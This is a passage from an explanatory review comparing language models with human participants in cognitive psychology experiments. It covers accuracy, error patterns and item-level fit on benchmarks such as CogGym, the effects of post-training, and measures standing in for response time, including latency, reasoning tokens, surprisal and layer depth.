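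In Hebrew, 29 percent of people answered correctly, and in Russian, 49 percent did. Gemini made no mistakes in any language, and Claude was right at least 93 percent of the time in each. ChatGPT was right more than 80 percent of the time in English and Hebrew but only 45 percent of the time in Russian, about the same as people.

Equal accuracy alone doesn't make that last result human-like. The study used one problem, translated into each language, and scored each answer only as right or wrong. ChatGPT may have had trouble with the Russian wording for reasons unrelated to why people failed. The human scores are also hard to interpret. Participants chose their own language and came largely from Facebook groups and personal contacts, so the three groups may have differed in more than language. Some people may also have ticked extra boxes because real check-in agents look at everyone's documents.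 The models were those behind the free chatbots of August 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), so even these results are more than a year old.

Gemini's perfect score makes it better at the task but less human-like. The lack of errors is an improvement if a researcher wants to know whether a model can apply a conditional rule. It is a serious flaw if the researcher wants to predict how people will answer, because Gemini's answers would lead them to expect everyone to solve a problem that four in five people get wrong. A perfect score is also nearly useless for finding out whether the model reasons as people do, because any system good enough at the task would get one.

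### The size of an effect and the mistakes behind it

When models still make mistakes, they can show an effect in the same direction as people but of a different size. The broadest evidence comes from Hou and colleagues, who tested 54 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) on 13 paradigms. They compared the models' average results with published human data in each condition.

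| Task and measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop: correct when word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Stroop: correct when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Stroop: answered with the word when they conflict | 4.2% | 37.6% |
| 2-back: false alarms on ordinary letters | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| 2-back: hit rate minus false-alarm rate on lures | 36.7 points | 4.8 points |

On the Stroop task, conflict between the word and its colour lowered people's accuracy by 5 points and models' accuracy by 37, about seven times as much. Most of the models' mistakes were of the expected kind, giving the word instead of the colour.

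The models' mistakes on the 2-back task also differed from people's. Both gave more false alarms on lures (recent letters at the wrong distance) than on ordinary letters, but this alone doesn't show that repetition confuses them in a similar way. The models also called about a third of the ordinary letters matches, and they accepted lures almost as often as real matches. People confused by a lure usually still know what they are looking for, whereas many of these models hardly distinguished real matches from other letters.

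The excess of false alarms on ordinary letters appeared in 39 of the 54 models. It remained when Hou and colleagues left out 16 models that gave nearly the same answer every time, and when they kept only the 32 models that could tell matches from non-matches better than chance. This second criterion was lenient, since 19 of those 32 models had a balanced accuracy below 60 percent.

At least one effect was about the right size. In a test of false memory, people study a list of related words and later tend to "recognise" a word that fits the theme but wasn't on the list. A warning about this lowered the rate of such errors by 5 points in both people and models. The overall rates were still far apart, at 77 percent for people and 45 percent for models without a warning. (The models could still see the list.)

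These averages mostly describe small models that answer without writing out their reasoning first. Only 9 of the 54 models had 27 billion parameters or more, only three reasoned first, and none was a closed model such as GPT or Claude. The three reasoning models were also small (4 to 14 billion parameters), but they were the only ones that separated real matches from lures better than people did. We can therefore infer little from these averages about the strongest current models.

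Larger models were not consistently more human-like. Among the nine largest, the Stroop conflict effect was only 4 points larger than in people, and the uncertainty range for that difference included zero. But their false-alarm rate on ordinary 2-back letters was 35 points higher than people's, an even larger gap than in the whole panel of models. Hou and colleagues chose the main measure for each task after seeing the first results, so the list of gaps needs to be confirmed on new models. Part of each gap may also come from rewriting the tasks as text.

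Some odd patterns in models' answers come mostly from a preference for a label, not from a lack of confidence. In one task, a participant sorts strings of letters by a hidden grammar and bets one or two sweets on each answer. People usually bet more when they feel surer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet, including one that sorted 87 percent of the strings correctly and still always bet low. But when Hou and colleagues labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90 percent of the time, whichever bet it stood for.

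Confidence ratings need similar care, because a model's stated confidence can miss information about which answers are right that its answer probabilities contain. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, people's stated confidence is higher for the right one 71 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for models and 50 percent by chance. But among 41 models whose probabilities Hou and colleagues could read for enough questions, the probability of the chosen answer was higher for the right one 76 percent of the time.

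On the Wason task, too, people and models show the same effect but make different mistakes. Under the earlier rule that a vowel must have an even number on its back, the right choice from the cards A, K, 4 and 7 is A and 7. Lampinen and colleagues made both people and models choose exactly two cards, and people most often chose the two that the rule mentions, A and 4. They also chose both letters or both numbers surprisingly often. Models made these mistakes less often, but they more often chose K, which can't break the rule, together with a number. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers adjusted the models' probabilities before scoring them, because without the adjustment some of the models' errors looked more human.

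### Agreement item by item

Two groups can make the same number and kind of mistakes but on different items. Lampinen and colleagues found that models tended to get the same arguments wrong as people did, even within a single condition. This is hard to explain by a general bias toward believable conclusions, since that bias should affect every item in the condition.

*CogGym* measures this kind of agreement across its 258 experiments, most of which are about everyday reasoning, such as who deserves blame for an accident or what somebody meant by a remark. Each of its 50 models answered every item ten times. If people rated items on a scale, each item provides a pair of numbers: the average human rating, $h_i$, and the model's average, $m_i$. If people chose between options, each option provides a pair: the share of people who chose it and the share of the model's runs that did. The measure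 of fit is the squared correlation between these pairs,

$$R^2 = \frac{\left[\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)\right]^2}{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2 \, \sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2},$$

where $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ are the averages over all items. An $R^2$ of 1 means that a straight line converts the model's averages exactly into the human ones, and 0 means that the model's averages are no help in predicting them.

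A model can have a high $R^2$ and still not meet the earlier standard of an effect of the same size. Suppose people rate how much three drivers are to blame at 20, 40 and 80 out of 100, and a model gives ratings of 50, 55 and 65. A straight line fits these ratings perfectly, so the $R^2$ is 1, but the model's differences are only a quarter as large as people's.

Even a perfect model would not reach 1, because an average over a few dozen people depends partly on which people took part. To estimate the resulting noise ceiling, *CogGym* splits the participants of an experiment at random into two halves and correlates the halves' average answers, repeating this 100 times. Half a group gives noisier averages than a whole one, so a standard correction estimates the correlation $r_{\text{full}}$ between two groups of full size from the correlation $r$ between halves:

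$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

If the halves correlate at 0.93, the corrected correlation is about 0.96, and its square is 0.93, the same as the average *CogGym* reports for text experiments. A second group of people of the same size would therefore predict the first group's averages with an $R^2$ of about 0.93. A model that predicted the true averages exactly could reach a slightly higher $R^2$, about 0.96, because its predictions would contain no sampling noise.

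The best model on text, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an $R^2$ of 0.59, compared with 0.07 for random answers. The best model reached 0.58 with images and 0.43 with video, although people were just as consistent on video. A model's fit could vary greatly even between experiments from the same paper.

Splitting one group of participants may overstate how well people agree, because both halves took the same experiment at the same time and place. *CogGym* therefore repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. Their averages matched the original ones with an $R^2$ of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same experiments. This gap between people and the model is smaller than the one found by splitting a group, and in three of the 15 experiments the model matched the original participants better than the new participants did. Errors in converting the experiments don't seem to explain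 the remaining gap.

The low fit is mostly not due to the models doing better than people, as they do in the Wason task. The source papers report accuracy for only 11 of the 258 experiments. On those, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 73 percent of the time and people 79 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The better Gemini did relative to people on an experiment, the closer its answers were to people's answers, although 11 experiments are too few to say how strong this tendency is.

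Individual items show more clearly that some differences between models and people are not differences in skill. In one experiment, a program produces the numbers 15, 39 and 35, and participants judge whether it is likely to produce 41. Only 18 percent of people thought so, while three leading models answered yes every time. Neither answer is wrong, because the models applied one rule, that all the numbers are odd, while people also seem to have considered how close 41 was to the numbers they had seen. In another experiment, somebody says that a new laptop cost \$51. People gave that exact price a probability of only about 19 percent and spread the rest over figures such as \$500 and \$1,000, while Gemini assigned it a probability of 100 percent.

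In tasks with pictures, some of the differences between models and people are plain mistakes by the models. When asked what was under a cloth in a picture, 97 percent of people recognised a bicycle. Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose a table every time, apparently because they mistook the outline of the cloth for the object itself.

### Too little variety

The strictest comparison of answers compares the whole distribution of a model's answers with that of people's. Suppose 60 percent of people call an action wrong and 40 percent call it acceptable. A model that answers "wrong" in every run matches the majority view but doesn't reproduce the disagreement among people.

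Language models' answers to the same item often vary less than people's. *CogGym* measured this variation with the temperature set to 1 and found that GPT-5.2's answers varied 72 percent as much as people's, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38 percent and Claude Opus's 10 percent. One reason is that the runs share the same parameters and prompt, so if the network puts 95 percent of its probability on one answer, most runs will give that answer.

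Training is probably another reason. After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) cites research showing that this further training makes a model's outputs less varied, and an argument that the usual training method leads toward a single preferred kind of answer even when it works as intended.

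One way around the problem is to ask a model to estimate what percentage of people would give each answer. This cut Gemini's median distance from the human distributions on text experiments from 0.29 to 0.11, where 0 is a perfect match. The best models averaged 0.10, and two halves of a human group differed by about 0.05. But this method only tests whether a model can predict how people's answers vary. Its own answers may not vary in the same way, just as a psychologist can predict that most people will fail the Wason task without failing it herself.

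### What further training does to the fit

*CogGym* finds that larger and newer models fit human answers better. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) finds that post-training, the further training that turns a text-continuing base model into an assistant, makes the model worse at predicting people. The two findings seem to conflict, because much of the recent progress in models comes from post-training.

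Binz and colleagues collected transcripts of whole experimental sessions from 208,021 participants, with nearly 26 million responses. A model follows the replay of a session and gives a probability to each possible next response. If $p_k$ is the probability it gives to what the person actually did at step $k$, its score over $N$ responses is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ln p_k,$$

and a lower score is better. Unlike $R^2$, this measure penalises overconfidence heavily. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose option A. A model that gives A a probability of 0.60 scores 0.67, while a model that gives it 0.95 scores 1.23, although both correctly expect most people to choose A.

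In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than the version made from it. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects were small but appeared in all three model families and every domain, and they were largest in language and reasoning tasks. Over successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the difference for instruction-following versions grew from 0.02 to 0.04, then 0.13 and 0.16, while the base models got better at predicting people.

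Overconfidence alone doesn't explain the loss. If post-training only made the models too sure of the same predictions, their most likely answer would still match people's choices as often as before, as it does with both models in the example. Binz and colleagues found that, on tasks with a fixed set of options, the models' most likely answer matched people's choices less often after post-training. Giving the models a participant's age, nationality, education or questionnaire results made almost no difference to how well they predicted individuals.

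The findings appear to conflict partly because the studies compare different things. *CogGym* compares assistants with other, mostly smaller or older assistants, whereas Binz and colleagues compare each assistant with its own base model. Suppose that, on some scale of human-likeness, an older base model scores 50 and its assistant version 49, while a newer base model scores 60 and its assistant version 56. Both findings would then be true, because the newer assistant is more human-like than the older one even though post-training lowers the score by four points instead of one.

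*CogGym* also found that, among open-weight models, fit rose strongly with the number of parameters, but newer models did not fit text or image experiments significantly better after controlling for size. On text experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an $R^2$ of 0.51, about the same as the 0.52 of GPT-4o, from 2024. These results weaken the claim that newer models are more human-like, at least for text.

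The tasks also differ in length. *CogGym* asks separate questions and averages the answers, while the sessions collected by Binz and colleagues often run for many rounds, in which people learn, get bored or change their minds. Shapira and colleagues found that the number of rounds can reverse which kind of model matches people better. They tested 120 pairs of base models and assistants, measuring how well each model's probabilities correlated with human choices. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In single-round games, the assistant did better about four times as often as the base model, and in one-off choices between lotteries about twice as often. Even within the longer games, the assistants did better in the first round, before the players had any history.

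Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training pushes a model toward what people approve of or what theory recommends. That helps the model predict people when they behave roughly as theory says, but over several rounds people also bluff and take revenge. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Binz and colleagues found a loss in every domain, including risky choice. The studies may differ because they used different measures. An assistant could predict the average choice between two lotteries better than its base model and still be too confident about what each person will choose.

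The test format probably matters too. *CogGym* requires the model to act as a participant and reply in a fixed data format, which suits a model trained to follow instructions. Researchers made Centaur by training a base model further on human responses. This training improved its predictions on new tasks in the session transcripts, but on *CogGym*'s text experiments it scored 0.42, below the 0.48 scored by the ordinary assistant made from the same base model. To separate the effect of post-training from the effects of format and measure, researchers would have to give base models and their assistant versions the same one-off questions, in a format both can handle, and score them with both measures.

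## Measures that stand in for human response time

Response times can be informative even when nearly all the answers are correct, as they were in Sternberg's memory experiment. A language model's answer doesn't come with a comparable time, so researchers have used clock time, the length of the reasoning trace, or an estimate of the computation instead. For models that answer at once, they have used numbers taken from the network's predictions. Papers often call all of these "effort", but the numbers measure different things and can rank the same two answers differently.

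### Where the seconds go

Latency, the clock time between sending a request to a model and receiving its answer, looks like the obvious counterpart of response time. It is roughly

$$\text{latency} \approx t_0 + \frac{n}{r},$$

where $t_0$ is the wait for the first token, $n$ is the number of tokens the model writes, including any reasoning trace, and $r$ is the number it writes per second. Of these, $n$ tells us the most about how the model dealt with the question. The wait $t_0$ includes the trip across the network, any queue at the server and the time the model needs to read the prompt. The speed $r$ depends largely on the hardware and on how many other people are using it.

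Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) measured these parts separately in *Late but Valuable*. They ran a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics processor and had it accept or reject laboratory samples based on noisy measurements. The model judged the same 36 cases with 8 requests running at once and again with 56.

| Average per answer | 8 requests at once | 56 requests at once |
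|---|---|---|
| Delay before sending the request | 0.1 s | 0.7 s |
| Wait for the first token | 2.0 s | 9.3 s |
| Writing the rest | 37.3 s | 77.4 s |
| Total | 39.4 s | 87.4 s |
| Tokens written | 1,359 | 1,430 |
| Tokens per second | 35.8 | 17.4 |

Answers on the busy server were 5 percent longer but took more than twice the time. A researcher who ran the easy items at a quiet hour and the hard ones at a busy hour could find a large effect of difficulty that came entirely from server load. According to *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), load slows answers because each generation step takes longer when the server generates many answers together, and because new requests have to wait once the server is full.

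Most researchers use commercial models and can't see what other requests the servers are handling. When *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) kept the question fixed and varied the length of the answer, latency tended to rise with length but also fluctuated, though less on a rented server that nobody else was using. Latency also depends on the distance to the server. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company times every provider from one data centre in the central United States, which may favour providers with servers nearby.

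Some differences in response time come from how companies build and run their models. Epoch AI found that the wait for the first token rose nearly in proportion to prompt length in two Claude models but curved upward more in two GPT models. A long reading passage could therefore slow one model more than another even if the question was equally easy for both. Speculative decoding also makes predictable text come out faster, because a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together.

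Measured response time also depends on when timing starts. In another experiment by Barazandeh and colleagues, their program took a median of 4.6 seconds to prepare requests and space them out, while the model typically answered in about 2 seconds. Timing from when the question became available would have measured mostly the program's delay.

Latency can still reflect difficulty if conditions are steady. Barazandeh and colleagues sorted 480 new decisions into three levels of difficulty before giving them to any model. From the easiest level to the hardest, the median time rose from 2.8 to 7.8 seconds for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 1.3 to 10.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1, both of which could reason before answering. Models that answered without reasoning stayed near 1 second at every level. The extra time was probably spent producing longer reasoning traces, and if so, counting tokens is simpler.

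### Timing an oral-surgery exam

In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* (June 2025), Nguyen, Ha and colleagues gave six models 1,766 multiple-choice questions from an oral-surgery textbook. They asked for answers without explanations so that differences in wordiness would not affect response times.

| Model | Correct | Median time | When right | When wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
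| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.1% | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.2 s |
| Copilot, quick mode | 77.9% | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| GPT-4o | 81.4% | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| o3 | 87.3% | 2.1 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s |
| Copilot, deep mode | 81.7% | 3.0 s | 3.0 s | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% | 3.1 s | 3.0 s | 3.5 s |

Four of the six models were significantly faster on the questions they got right. For the three slow models, which reason before answering, the difference was about half a second. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that when such a model's early reasoning fails, it keeps looking for a solution. But hard questions could cause both longer reasoning and more mistakes, and the study had no separate measure of difficulty. Asking a model the same question many times and comparing response times for its right and wrong answers could tell these explanations apart.

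The times are also less precise than they look. Nguyen and colleagues sent the questions in batches of ten and recorded the time for each batch, but they don't explain in the main text how they obtained a time for each question. If they divided each batch's time by ten, every question in a batch has the same time, and the result shows only that batches with more mistakes took longer.

Figures like these can help a teacher decide whether a model is quick enough for a live quiz. They also suggest that something about the questions affected how long the reasoning models took. They can't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 50% more reasoning than o3, because the two ran on different companies' servers. They also can't show that either model slowed down on the same questions as people, since no people took the test.

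### Counting reasoning tokens

The number of tokens in a reasoning trace doesn't depend on server speed. In 2025, de Varda and others reported that this number tends to be higher on problems that take people longer, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Comparing these counts requires knowing what each one includes.

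Each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared the text that models returned in mid-2025 with the number of tokens billed. Open-weight models averaged between 3 and 3.4 characters per token. At those rates, the same 10,200-character trace would count as 3,400 tokens in one model and 3,000 in another. Researchers can remove this difference by running all traces through one tokenizer, but only if they have the full text. Artificial Analysis used a common tokenizer until November 2026, when it switched to the counts that providers report.

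Many companies don't release the full reasoning trace, because competitors could train their own models on it. Users see a summary or condensed version written by a smaller model. In the Nous Research data, OpenAI's models and most of the Claude models returned only about 0.3 characters of text per billed token, a tenth of the usual amount. This visible text didn't get longer when the hidden trace did, so its length is useless as a measure of effort. Gemini's condensed traces were about a third of the normal length but grew with the original.

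Providers' counts of reasoning tokens were sometimes unreliable. Some covered only the reasoning summary, and others exceeded the total for the whole response. Nous Research therefore relied mainly on total billed tokens, which include the final answer.

Even correct counts from the same tokenizer can reflect a model's writing style. On a problem about apples on six trees, DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 3,104 reasoning tokens and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used 268. In the traces Nous Research published, both found the right answer, 220. DeepSeek-R1 wrote full sentences and continued for more than 30 lines after finding it, while gpt-oss-120b wrote in clipped phrases and checked its result briefly. The nearly twelvefold difference in tokens doesn't mean the problem was twelve times as hard for DeepSeek-R1.

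Style matters less within one model, but familiarity can still affect trace length. Nous Research gave the models well-known logic puzzles and altered versions of them. Traces were shortest for the well-known versions and much longer for the altered ones, although changing a number in two mathematics problems made almost no difference. A short trace can therefore mean that the model recognised the puzzle, not that the puzzle was easy. People also answer familiar puzzles quickly, but few participants have seen as many puzzles as a language model has.

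### From tokens to operations

A token also costs more to produce in a large model than in a small one. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter and each token:

$$\text{operations} \approx 2 \times N_{\text{active}} \times n.$$

Here $N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of parameters the network uses for a given token. It can be much smaller than the total because many recent models send each token through only a few of their parts.

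Two models can write the same number of tokens but differ sevenfold in computation. A 500-token answer takes about 5 trillion operations for a model with 5 billion active parameters and about 37 trillion for one with 37 billion. These are roughly the sizes of gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1. On the apple problem, DeepSeek-R1 also wrote more tokens, which widened the gap. Its reasoning took about 230 trillion operations and gpt-oss-120b's about 2.7 trillion, a ratio of about 86.

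The rule leaves out the computation needed to read the prompt, which a researcher can add by including the prompt's tokens in $n$. It also leaves out most of the computation for attention, which grows with the length of the text and can become considerable in very long traces. For most closed models, only the company can apply the rule, because the number of active parameters is secret.

The estimate is most useful for comparing models. For items within one model, it adds almost no information beyond the token count, since it multiplies every token by the same number. A larger total doesn't mean that a problem was harder for a model, because a large model uses more operations than a small one even to name the capital of Australia.

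### Surprisal and reading time

Models that answer without a trace do about the same amount of computation for every token, so neither tokens nor operations can show which words or questions they find difficult. For reading, psychologists have long used the model's probabilities instead. The surprisal of a word $w$ is

$$s(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{the text before it}).$$

A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits. If the model splits a word into several tokens, the researcher adds up the tokens' surprisals.

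People spend longer on words with higher surprisal. Researchers measure this by tracking readers' eyes with a camera or by using self-paced reading, in which people see a text one word at a time and press a button for the next word. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) reviews research that found, across more than two million measurements, that reading time rises linearly with surprisal, so a drop in probability from 1/2 to 1/4 slows readers about as much as a drop from 1/512 to 1/1,024.

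As language models improved, their predictions of reading time first got better and then got worse. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families on two collections of reading times. They predicted the times from simple facts such as word length, then added each model's surprisal and measured how much the predictions improved. In every family, the smallest model, with about 125 million parameters, improved the predictions most, and each larger model improved them less than the one before.

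The larger models underestimated how long people spend on nouns, adjectives and especially names. For example, after "the Chilean poet Pablo", a large model may assign "Neruda" a probability close to 1, while many readers are less sure what comes next. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) attributes the problem mainly to the amount of training text. Most of the models tested predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training and got worse with further training. Models now train on thousands of times as much text, so the newest model is probably a poor default for predicting reading times.

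Surprisal measures how improbable a word is under a language model. It can predict human effort because people tend to slow down on the same improbable words, but it doesn't measure how much work the model does, since the model takes no longer to process "Neruda" than "the".

### Looking inside a single forward pass

Although a forward pass always goes through the same number of layers, a prediction may form in an early layer or a late one. Normally, the model converts only the last layer's output into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's output to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. A refinement, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer.

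Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, used both methods to re-examine the finding about large models, testing 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters. The inner layers of the larger models predicted human reading at least as well as small models did, so the poor fit came from looking only at the last layer.

The best layer also depended on the human task. For one set of stories, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved predictions of self-paced reading about three times as much as surprisal from the last fifth. When people read the same stories in the slower maze task, where they choose which of two words continues the sentence, the last fifth improved predictions more than the first, by a factor of about twenty with the logit lens and four with the tuned lens. So the direction of the difference seems solid, but its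 size depends heavily on the lens.

Riccio and Maturo point out that Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer using the same data on which they scored it. A large model has more layers to choose from (48 in the largest GPT-2, compared with 12 in the smallest), so it is more likely to get a good score by chance. This may have inflated the large models' scores, but it doesn't explain why early layers also did better on average in self-paced reading.

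Other researchers look at how far through the network an answer settles. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois, which is Springfield. On questions about capitals, one medium-sized model favoured the bigger city in its middle layers and the real capital by the end. The smallest model favoured the wrong city throughout, and the largest favoured the right one.

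For each question, Hu and colleagues recorded the layer from which the model consistently preferred the correct answer. Using this and similar measures alongside the model's final probabilities often improved predictions of people's accuracy and response times, and of how often they pressed backspace while typing. But many combinations of a model, a layer measure and a human measure showed almost no relationship, so a researcher who had chosen just one combination in advance could easily have found nothing.

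Riccio and Maturo wanted to know whether the depth at which a word settles matters beyond how surprising it finally is. If $s_i$ is the word's surprisal after layer $i$ of $L$, with $s_0$ taken before the first layer, they define its resolution depth as

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{i-\frac{1}{2}}{L}\,|s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} |s_i - s_{i-1}|}.$$

A word's depth is the average position in the network at which its surprisal changes, on a scale from 0 (the start) to 1 (the end), with larger changes counting for more. Suppose a network has four layers, and the surprisal of two words falls from 10 bits to 2. If the first word goes 10, 4, 3, 2, 2, its depth is 0.22. If the second goes 10, 9, 8, 4, 2, its depth is 0.59. Their final surprisal is the same, so ordinary surprisal theory predicts no difference between them.

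Across ten models and nearly 82,000 words from eight collections of reading data, people read words with a greater depth, and the words right after them, more slowly. The effect disappeared when Riccio and Maturo shuffled the order of the layers. It was also very small, improving predictions only about 2 percent as much as surprisal did. For GPT-2 and for Pythia, another model family, it depended on a single collection each, and the average across collections was not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.37). Mamba, which has a different architecture, updates a running memory after each word and calculates an internal "timestep" for every update. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, 2026) found that the timestep helps predict reading times even after accounting for surprisal from GPT-2.

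In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of depth to reasoning traces. They counted a token as "deep-thinking" if the model's prediction came close to its final form only in about the last 15 percent of the layers. They sorted answers to mathematics and science questions into five groups by the share of such tokens. Groups with a higher share were usually more accurate (average correlation 0.69). When they sorted the answers by length instead, the correlation with accuracy was −0.59.

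Chen and colleagues conclude that length is an unreliable measure of effort, which follows if effort is supposed to lead to success. But a stand-in for response time doesn't have to predict success, because people often spend longest on the problems they get wrong. If the groups mixed easy and hard questions, one would expect a good measure of difficulty to correlate negatively with accuracy. The correlations are also rough because each is based on only five groups, and the result weakened with a looser threshold for "close". Chen and colleagues didn't compare their measure with human response times.

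Measures of depth also give conflicting results. In an example from Chen and colleagues, words like "and" and "is" settled early, but Riccio and Maturo found that, among equally surprising words, the ones that settled late were more often words of this kind. Riccio and Maturo also tried measures that mark the single layer where a prediction settles, much as Chen and colleagues do, and these didn't help predict reading times. Whichever measure researchers use, a late-settling token takes no more computation than an early-settling one.

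### A planner that pays for its thinking

In all these cases, researchers choose a number after the model has run and test whether it behaves like response time. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) instead builds time into the model from the start. The model is a small network of 100 units, not a language model. It moves through a maze of 16 squares and receives a reward each time it reaches a hidden goal, then restarts from a random square. Each round lasts 20 simulated seconds. A move takes 400 milliseconds, but the network can also stop and simulate up to eight moves ahead, which takes 120 milliseconds.

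The network learned from rewards that looking ahead was sometimes worth the lost time, although nobody had programmed when it should do so. It looked ahead more at the start of each trip and when it was far from the goal. It received less reward when the researchers shuffled the timing of its look-aheads.

The 94 people who played the same game also thought longest in those situations. To estimate their thinking time, Jensen and colleagues first timed them following a path marked on the screen. This required no planning, so it gave an estimate of how long seeing and pressing a key took. The method follows the logic of Donders's subtraction and likewise assumes that planning leaves everything else unchanged.

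The match was much weaker for individual decisions. People's thinking time had a correlation of 0.19 with the network's probability of looking ahead, and 0.07 after accounting for the distance to the goal. Distance alone had a higher correlation with thinking time, at 0.27. The network's average thinking time was within about 50 milliseconds of people's, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had chosen the 120 milliseconds themselves. They did not build in when the network would pause to think. A language model in a typical experiment has no comparable reason to keep its trace short, because a longer one doesn't leave it less time for the next question.

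### What each measure can compare

| Measure | What it tracks | What confounds it | What it can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | The wait for a complete answer | Server load, hardware, network, prompt length | Items within one model, on a steady server |
| Reasoning tokens | The length of the written reasoning | Tokenizer, writing style, hidden traces, familiar problems | Items within one model; models only roughly |
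| Estimated operations | The arithmetic needed to write the answer | Unknown model sizes, the cost of attention in long texts | Models, for computation but not for difficulty |
| Surprisal | How unexpected a word is to the model | Model size, amount of training text, choice of layer | Words within one model; across models, only how well each predicts reading times |
| Depth at which a prediction settles | Where in the network the answer takes shape | The lens, the definition of "settled", final surprisal | Items within one model; models only tentatively, as a fraction of their layers |
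| Simulated time in the planning model | How often the network looks ahead | The cost the researchers chose for each look-ahead | Situations within the model, and their pattern with the human one |

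## Reasoning length and human response time

Researchers can count the tokens a reasoning model produces on each problem and check whether the problems that take the most tokens also take people the longest. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, did this for seven kinds of task and found a close match. Their study appeared in *PNAS*, which by the spring of 2026 had also published three letters disputing what the match means, and a reply to each. The critics mostly accept that token counts and response times rise together, but question whether this reveals anything about how the models reason.

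### Seven tasks, from sums to coloured grids

The tasks were sums written in digits, sums written in words, syllogisms, formal logic, comparisons (if Ann is taller than Bo and Bo is taller than Cy, is Ann taller than Cy?), everyday judgments about cause and effect, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The main model was DeepSeek-R1, and five other open-weight reasoning models gave similar results.

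Within each task, the researchers correlated the length of R1's traces with people's response times on the same problems. The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 and averaged 0.57. A correlation of 0.57 leaves about two thirds of the variation in people's times unexplained, but some of the unexplained variation is noise that no model could predict. For example, only 24 people solved the syllogisms, so the average times for those problems are imprecise. The logic task had only 20 problems, so a measured correlation of 0.57 could reflect a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

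Long problems can produce a correlation like this by themselves. They take people longer to read, and a model that starts by restating the problem will write more. A partial correlation removes this influence. If $x$ is trace length, $y$ is response time and $z$ is problem length, it is

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

If, for example, reasoning-trace length and human response time correlate at 0.6, and each correlates with problem length at 0.5, the partial correlation controlling for problem length is 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47. In the actual data, controlling for problem length lowered the average correlation from 0.57 to 0.43, so reading explains part of the match but leaves much of it unexplained.

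Reasoning training also seems to explain only part of the correlation. The model that R1 was built from had no such training, and its average correlation was 0.44.

Across tasks, the correlation was higher, at 0.97 compared with 0.57, but it comes from only seven points, one average for each task. A single unusual task can produce a high correlation among so few points. For example, if six tasks take people 9 to 11 seconds and a model 900 to 1,100 tokens, with no relation between the two, adding a seventh task that takes 20 seconds and 2,000 tokens can raise the correlation to 0.96.

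ARC puzzles took both people and models the longest, which may explain part of the correlation between reasoning length and human response time. They can't explain all of it, because *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) excluded them and still found a correlation of 0.89 across the other six tasks, using two different models.

A more serious weakness is that almost anyone could have predicted the order of the tasks, since sums are quick and ARC puzzles are slow. The tasks also differ in how much there is to read and how many steps a solution needs. Either difference could produce the same order in a person and in a program that works quite differently. Nearly any system that can solve the problems would probably pass this test, which puts the likelihood ratio near 1 and makes passing weak evidence for a shared process. The smaller correlations within each task are more informative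 because the problems there are more alike.

According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the group concluded that reasoning models approach thinking as people do in at least one important way. It doesn't claim that the models recreate human intelligence, and it still wants to know whether they represent information as the brain does.

### Offensive posts, missing explanations and visual search

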